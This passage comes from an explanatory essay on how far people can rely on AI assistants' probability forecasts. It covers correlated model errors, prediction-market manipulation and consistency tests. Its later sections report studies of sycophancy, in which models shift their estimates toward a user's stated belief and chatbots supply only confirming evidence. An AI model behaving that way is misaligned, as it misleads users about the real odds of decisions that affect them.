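| Alone, errors unrelated | 20 points | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Alone, errors slightly related | 20 points | 0.2 | 9.0 points |
| With the assistant | 12 points | 0.77 | 10.5 points |

The assistant improves each person's estimate but makes the average worse. Adding another million people would hardly improve the last figure. The average is only slightly worse than in the second row, though, and an assistant that cut each person's error to 8 points would bring the error of the average down to 7. A shared adviser can therefore help a crowd, but it does a lot of harm when people's own errors were nearly independent or when the adviser isn't much better than they are.

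The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 past Metaculus questions. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, so asking a second and third chatbot is a weak check on the first.

The figure somewhat exaggerates the models' shared mistakes, because Spiro measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both gave heads a 50% chance on the same fair coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither made a mistake. A more direct sign of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

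Spiro also tested whether the models influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models later gave, but mostly because both moved toward the truth. The remaining effect could easily be due to chance. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are experienced forecasters who are less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the general public is unaffected.

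*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that groups of different models became more accurate by discussing a question, while groups of copies of one model did not. Public debate would therefore be safer if people used several assistants built on different models, and safer still if they wrote down their own estimates before asking.

Agreement between assistants can also come from shared sources. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots read the polls and betting markets two weeks before the election. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without those sources, six expected Republicans to keep the Senate. The unanimous forecast was right, but its agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than to ten because the chatbots had relied on the same sources.

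### Bias and manipulation

If an assistant is biased toward "yes", both sides of an argument can get the number they want. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that crime will rise next year, and the assistant adds 10 points to the probability of whatever outcome the question names. One side can ask whether crime will rise, the other can ask whether it will stay level or fall, and both can post "60%". Even without this bias, a campaigner can ask several assistants in several wordings and publish only the answer that best supports their case. A forecast shown under a post would need a fixed wording that neither side chose.

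Companies, the governments that regulate them, and the texts that a model learns from can also introduce political bias. Alexander mentions all three and expects that assistants from different companies or countries may disagree as a result.

Outsiders can influence a forecast by planting sources for the assistant to find. In August 2026, a 21-year-old man admitted to inventing a polling company and releasing fake election polls, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). He called it an experiment to see how fast the numbers would spread through news stories and social media. An assistant that searches the web could pick up such a poll too.

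Even one fake poll could distort the forecast in a close race. If a candidate averages 50% in four genuine polls and gets 58% in a fifth, fake one, the average rises to 51.6%. With a typical error of 2 points, the formula above then gives the candidate a 79% chance of winning instead of 50%. A careful forecaster would give an unknown pollster much less weight, so it helps to ask which polls an estimate relies on.

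People can also try to manipulate market prices. Public Notice's *How Kalshi infects the news* describes a CNN segment that presented a 43% chance of Donald Trump acquiring part of Greenland as the view of people betting real money. A few days earlier, trades worth only $24,000 had moved that price from 30% to 39%. Fortune (2026) describes how candidates who bet on themselves could look stronger than they are, get better coverage and win over voters. Large, busy markets are harder to move. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) discusses research by the political scientist Andy Hall, who found that manipulation is not easy and that its effect on voters is uncertain.

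### Copying the market while trading in it

AI systems now help set market prices as well as copy them. Agents such as Polystrat trade on Polymarket around the clock for their users, as Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* reports. If these agents also take their estimates from the market price, a mistake in that price can last because nobody is bringing in new information.

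Copying also makes one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose a voter who thinks a race is even sees 60% on a prediction market, 60% on the news and 60% from an assistant. If these were three independent readings, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would justify a probability of 77%. If the news and the assistant both took the figure from the market, the voter has only one reading, which justifies 60%.

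An error can spread this way without any AI. Westwood and colleagues describe how, on election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial results led it to briefly give Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Prices on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped for a short time. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that AI agents could spread such errors faster because many of them read and act on the same price at almost the same time, but it describes its strongest claims about this as speculative.

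Traders who do their own research counteract the loop. If someone pushes a price from 50% to 60% without good reason, an agent with an independent estimate of 50% can make money by betting against the change. One AI company founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A program that only copied prices could not have done this.

### Prediction markets as a common reference

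Alexander expects prediction markets to matter most when assistants disagree. If one assistant predicts that a candidate would be a good president and another predicts the opposite, people can trust the one that wins money from the others in the market, or ignore the assistants and use the market price. AI traders would also make it cheap to research thousands of questions that now attract too little money to be worth a human expert's time.

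Prediction markets' record in elections gives this idea some support. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reports that markets identified the winners of several key midterm races better than late polls did. But a *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets were no better than ordinary election forecasts for most of the campaign and did better only near the end, when the polls were out of date. Earlier in the year, markets had also been badly wrong about results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

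A common reference should also give everyone the same number, but the markets often don't. Good Authority summarizes a study by Clinton and Huang, which found that exchanges priced the same contract differently in the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. A bet on Harris and a bet on Trump should have cost $1 together, since one would pay out $1, but on 62 of 65 days they didn't. Markets on minor questions, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, were the least accurate. This is a problem for Alexander's plan to open many more small markets, unless AI traders do improve them.

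The prices also don't come from a broad public. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that the top 1% of bettors accounted for 68% of the money traded on the midterms. These bettors may be the best informed, but outsiders don't know who they are. About 90% of the trading on Kalshi is sports betting, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), so the billions traded on the site each month are a poor guide to how much money is behind a political price. Public Notice cites reports that Kalshi pays CNN to promote its data and that CNN is not allowed to show Polymarket's odds, even where Polymarket's market is larger.

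An assistant could avoid some of these problems by reporting the market price, how much money people have bet, and its own estimate, made before it saw the price. Readers could tell from a large gap between the price and the estimate that the question is still open, and agreement would be stronger evidence than it is when the assistant copies the price. For now, the assistant's own estimate would often be weak, as it was for ForecastBench's own test models.

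## When can a user reasonably rely on an assistant's estimate?

A woman who works for a furniture company asks an assistant how likely the company is to lay off at least a tenth of its staff by the end of next year. The assistant searches the web and answers 20%. She can adopt that number, adjust it or ignore it. Philosophers have studied this choice as the problem of deferring to an expert.

### Adopting someone else's probability

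Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. If she gives a 60% chance of rain, Elga's own probability of rain becomes 60%, and the same goes for any other number she might give. In general, a person treats an adviser as an expert about a claim H if, for every number p,

P(H | the adviser gives H a probability of p) = p

This rule resembles the definition of calibration, except that it is about what the listener should believe rather than how often events happen. Roussos (2020) connects the two in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. Someone who knows that a forecaster is calibrated can expect 30% of the events forecast at 30% to happen, so 30% is the right number to adopt. Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, but Roussos argues that deferring to them can still be reasonable. Listeners usually don't know in which direction the forecasts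 are wrong, and they would do worse by keeping their own uninformed guess.

The standard Bayesian alternative is to treat the 20% as evidence. To do that, the woman would have to know how often the assistant gives 20% before layoffs and how often it does so when none are coming. Roussos objects that real people have no opinion about such frequencies.

According to Elga, deferring completely to an adviser means trusting both her information and her judgment. Her judgment can fail, as when the forecaster is drunk. Her information can also be incomplete. Elga imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives a 5% chance of rain. He shouldn't adopt the 5%, but he shouldn't ignore it either. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru:

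P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

A user who knows something the assistant doesn't can type it in and ask again, whereas someone listening to a forecaster on television has to guess what she would say if she knew it.

### A fact the assistant doesn't have

Suppose the woman's manager has just told her department to stop hiring, and nobody outside the company knows. She guesses that 60% of companies planning large layoffs would do this first, compared with 20% of other companies. The freeze is therefore three times as likely if layoffs are coming. The assistant's 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by three gives odds of 0.75, and

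0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

If she would start looking for another job at any probability above 30%, the freeze changes her decision.

The calculation is wrong if the assistant has already used the fact. For example, if the assistant read a local newspaper article about the freeze, its 20% estimate already accounts for the freeze, and multiplying by three would count it twice.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. The assistant may not know about the freeze but may have read that sales are falling, which often leads to both freezes and layoffs. The woman then has to compare how likely a freeze is at companies with falling sales that are planning layoffs and at those that aren't. If a freeze is only 1.5 times as likely at those planning layoffs, the probability rises to 27%, which is below her threshold. She can reduce the risk of double counting by asking the assistant which facts it based its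 estimate on before she mentions her own.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends that people treat an AI's output as one reason to combine with their others, rather than as a replacement for them. People can do this by multiplying the odds, as long as they count each reason only once.

### Five conditions for relying on the number

She can adopt the 20% as it stands if five conditions hold. Each rules out one way in which deferring could mislead her.

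A user can reasonably rely on an assistant's estimate only if the assistant has a good record on similar questions whose outcomes are known. That record is the only direct evidence that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Accuracy varies so much with the type of question that a good record on elections or share prices is little evidence of accuracy on layoffs at a mid-sized company.

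The question has to be precise, or the user and the assistant may take the same number to refer to different events. For example, an assistant might estimate a 20% chance that a user's company will lay off a tenth of its staff. If the user reads this as a 20% chance of losing her own job, she is applying the estimate to an event the assistant didn't assess.

A user can reasonably rely on an assistant's estimate only if the assistant's information is current. An expert is supposed to know at least as much about the subject as the listener, but an estimate based only on the assistant's training may not account for a company losing its largest customer last month. Users can quickly check this by looking at the date of the newest source the assistant cites.

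The estimate should also be well clear of her decision threshold, since an error matters only if it moves her across. She can measure the distance by how strong a missing fact would have to be to change her decision:

(odds at the threshold) / (odds of the estimate)

If her threshold is 30% and the assistant's estimate is 20%, a missing fact would raise the estimate to the threshold if it were about 1.7 times (0.43/0.25) as likely when layoffs are coming as when they aren't. Many ordinary facts are that strong, so she should look further before she decides. If the assistant had given 5%, the missing fact would have to be about eight times as likely, and she could reasonably stop there.

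Finally, the assistant must not have adjusted its estimate to fit what the user hopes to hear. If she says she is sure her job is safe, and the assistant lowers its estimate of the chance that she will lose it just because she said so, the estimate partly reflects her own opinion.

Few estimates from an ordinary assistant meet all five conditions, mainly because users rarely have the record. Elga also thinks it is rarely right to defer completely, even to a good adviser. He would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow but not if she predicted a rain of eggplants, and nobody can be certain that they have picked a good adviser. A user can still start from an estimate that meets only some of the conditions and check it in the following ways.

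| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability of the opposite event | Estimates that contradict each other | An error that affects both estimates |
| Ask again in a new conversation, in neutral words | The influence of loaded wording or earlier messages | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Ask a different model | A misread question or a missed source | Mistakes that the models share |
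| Look up a market price or a base rate | An outdated or wildly wrong estimate | Whether this case is typical |
| Keep a log of estimates and outcomes | A regular tendency to go too high or too low | Much about rare events or a new model |

### Estimates that contradict each other

Suppose the woman asks in a new conversation how likely the company is *not* to make these layoffs, and the assistant answers 70%. The two estimates add up to 90%. If she could bet at these odds, she could pay 20 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if the layoffs happen and 70 cents for one worth 1 euro if they don't, and she would make 10 cents either way. Bets that guarantee a profit like this are called a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities allows one exactly when no consistent view of the world could produce those probabilities.

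In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten rules of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the test of opposites on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. A model failed if its two estimates were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's share price movements. They asked each model 14 related questions in separate sessions and calculated how much the answers would have to change to be consistent with one another. On average, the largest change needed was 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models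 also tended to be more accurate, although the differences in accuracy were small.

Asking the opposite question works best as a check in a separate conversation. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself less when Andrews and Sarkar gave it an event and its opposite together, and almost never when they gave it all 14 questions at once. Repeating the same question is no substitute, because 95% of that model's answers were identical in all five attempts. A user who got 20% five times might think the estimate was reliable, even if the opposite question would have produced 70% rather than 80%.

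If there are more than two possible outcomes, the user should ask about each one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 points. When asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to be right, it gave probabilities that added up to 114% on average.

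Passing these checks is weak evidence that an estimate is right. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the test of opposites, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Many current models also pass the simple tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two measures of whether their probabilities for an event's outcomes were consistent with each other.

A check with conditional probabilities is more demanding. The chance that the company makes layoffs and the woman loses her job in them should equal

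P(layoffs) × P(she loses her job | layoffs)

If the assistant gives a 20% chance of the layoffs and a 30% chance that she loses her job if they happen, it should give a 6% chance of both. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared, those that broke this rule more tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from the news. For the test of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These figures come from a small set of 2024 models and compare forecasters with one another, so they don't show that a consistent answer from one model is more likely to be right than an inconsistent one.

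When a user finds a contradiction between two estimates, comparing both with the threshold is more useful than averaging them. In the layoff example, the first answer gives a 20% chance of layoffs and the second implies 30%. At a threshold of 50%, both lead to the same decision, so the contradiction doesn't matter. At 25%, they lead to different decisions, so she knows that the wording of her question can change what she decides and that she needs better evidence. Averaging the two would give 25%, but that may not be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected itself in a similar way, and it became more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

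### When two assistants disagree

A user who asks a second model cannot treat both models as experts and also compromise between them. Suppose two assistants only ever give 20% or 40%, and a user averages them when they differ. Whenever the first gives 20%, she ends up at 20% or 30%, depending on the second. Her estimates in these cases average more than 20%, but treating the first assistant as an expert requires that average to be exactly 20%. The philosopher Schwarz, discussing a proof by Gallow, explains that other kinds of compromise fail too. If she always lets one assistant overrule the other, she no longer defers to the one overruled.

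Averaging the two assistants' estimates can still be a good policy. It means the user treats neither assistant as a full expert, which is reasonable when she has seen neither one's record. Before averaging, she should ask both how they understood the question and what their newest source is. If one counted only announced layoffs and the other included expiring contracts, the average wouldn't be a valid estimate of either. Agreement between them is less informative, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

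### When the user hopes for a particular answer

People often reveal what they believe when they ask for an estimate. An assistant should sometimes take that belief into account, since the user may know something. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines sycophancy as moving further toward the user's view than its value as evidence justifies. If the woman writes "I'm sure they won't lay anyone off", the assistant should lower its estimate only if employees write this more often when no layoffs are coming. If hopeful employees write it about equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

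Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two effects. Models estimated, for example, how a negotiation would end or whether people in a certain country would find an action acceptable. In one version the question contained no opinion, in another a named person believed in a particular outcome, and in a third the user did ("I believe"). If the models treated the belief only as evidence, it should matter little whose belief it was. The table shows what the average shifts would do to an estimate of 50%:

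| Model | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

The user's belief had a larger effect than another person's in all four models, but the difference was small in the two commercial ones. All of these models are small or old by late 2026, so the effect sizes may not apply to current assistants. The experiment used a single plain statement of belief, whereas a worried user may repeat a hope throughout a long conversation.

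Irrelevant remarks can also affect estimates. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions about share prices. The notes that made GPT-OSS-120B's answers contradict one another the most were "My gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." If a note pulls the estimates for both an event and its opposite toward 70%, they can't add up to 100%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the answers less consistent.

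The simplest protection is to ask in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, and without saying which answer the user wants. The woman could also ask on behalf of an imaginary investor who has no stake in her job. If the estimate changes from 10% to 20%, her earlier messages probably influenced it. If it doesn't change, she has ruled out this problem but not others.

Neutral wording doesn't help if the user asks for only one side of the evidence. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that no layoffs are coming and asks for signs that the company is healthy. The assistant finds three, all true. If she treats each sign as 1.5 times as likely at a company that isn't planning layoffs as at one that is, her confidence rises to 93%. But an assistant could find three good signs at almost any company, so these should hardly change her estimate.

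Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this. A person who reasons perfectly, but doesn't know that the evidence was chosen to fit their guess, becomes more and more confident in the guess without getting closer to the truth on average. The paper also reports an experiment in which 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, with further examples from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among people who got randomly chosen examples, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who got the chatbot's ordinary behavior, 5.9% did, and this group's confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses.

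The chatbot in the game gave no probability estimates, but the same thing can happen to someone who asks for reasons after getting one. It is safer to ask for the strongest evidence on both sides, and to ask what the assistant would expect to find if the user were wrong.

### Keeping a log

A user can test whether an assistant's probabilities match what happens only by keeping a log of estimates and outcomes. The user has to write down every estimate before the outcome is known, along with the exact question and the model's name.

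The log is more useful if it also contains the user's own estimates, made before asking, because the user can then check both sets against outcomes to see whose judgment is better. Disagreement alone can't show this. Elga argues that it would be absurd to conclude that you are a better judge than a friend merely by noting that the two of you often disagree and assuming that your friend made most of the mistakes. If the assistant and the user were equally skilled, the assistant would be closer to the truth on at least 15 of 20 unrelated questions only about 2% of the time. A result that good is enough to justify giving the assistant more weight on similar questions.

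### The treaty that Alexander hoped for

An estimate is harder to accept when it is unwelcome. Scott Alexander found this when he asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow down AI under a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. His movement wants such a treaty, but the systems put the chances at 1% and 2.2%, and he set their answers aside.

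He gives two reasons on Astral Codex Ten. The first is that forecasters have proved themselves on simple questions about the near future, such as who will win an election, but there is less evidence about how well they predict strange, long-term events that involve a whole society. The second is that AI experts, including many people in his movement, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But he admits that it is "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time they seriously challenge his worldview, when he worries in the same essay about other people being too stubborn to trust them.

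His first reason is sound. No country has signed a treaty like this one, so neither system can have a record on similar questions. The question, as he reports it, also has no deadline, so it fails at least two of the conditions for adopting an estimate unchanged.

The second reason is weaker. The experts' successful predictions were mostly about how fast AI would improve, which doesn't show that they can predict whether two governments will agree to a treaty.

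Disregarding an estimate is principled if the user would also have disregarded a welcome one. If the systems had given the treaty a 60% chance, the lack of a record would have been just as good a reason to doubt them. Someone who decides to doubt an assistant only after seeing an unpleasant number is probably doing so because they hope it is wrong. A user can guard against this double standard by writing down which questions an assistant is good for before seeing its answer.

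A principled user also has to replace the number with another estimate. The lack of a record means the true probability could be well above or below 1%, so it doesn't by itself support a higher estimate. To raise the estimate from 1% to 10%, Alexander would need evidence that is 11 times as likely if the treaty is coming as if it isn't. Private knowledge of serious talks between the two governments might be that strong. Knowing that his own movement is working hard for the treaty probably isn't, because people campaign for many treaties that never happen, and the systems' estimates may already reflect the campaign.

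He can therefore reasonably decline to adopt the 1% as his own probability, but he should still count the estimates as evidence, because two systems with good records on other questions both rated the treaty very unlikely. He could ask what would have to happen before a treaty, and then watch for it.

### What providers would have to publish

An individual user can log perhaps fifty estimates a year, while a provider can test thousands. The provider could help users most by publishing a table of stated probabilities and actual frequencies, broken down by subject and time horizon. The woman could rely on the 20% with much more confidence if the table showed that the assistant had given about 20% on 900 questions about company decisions within 18 months, and that the answer turned out to be yes for 190 of them. The table would need to give the number of cases in each group and cover the version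 she is using, with and without web search.

Providers would also have to explain how they measured these figures. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a technical choice in how they converted small models' word probabilities into confidence changed the calibration error by 0.15 on average. In the same study, the models' accuracy at classifying a short text fell by 6 to 47 percentage points when the researchers moved the instruction away from the text. Calibration figures from one carefully written prompt may therefore not hold for the prompts people actually type. Xu and colleagues report an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't even describe the software around the model.

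Providers can publish consistency results for ten-year forecasts immediately, but they can't publish an accuracy record until the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share price movements two, five and ten years ahead. The answers were three to four times as inconsistent as those about the next day, though the inconsistency was still less than one percentage point. A consistency test can identify some poor long-range forecasters, but an assistant can pass it and still be inaccurate.

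It would also help to have two figures that users can't easily measure themselves: how far the assistant's estimates move when a user states a hope or an opinion that carries no information, and how often its forecasts merely repeat a market price. With each estimate, the assistant could also give the date of its newest source and the main facts it used, so that the woman would know whether it had already considered her company's hiring freeze.
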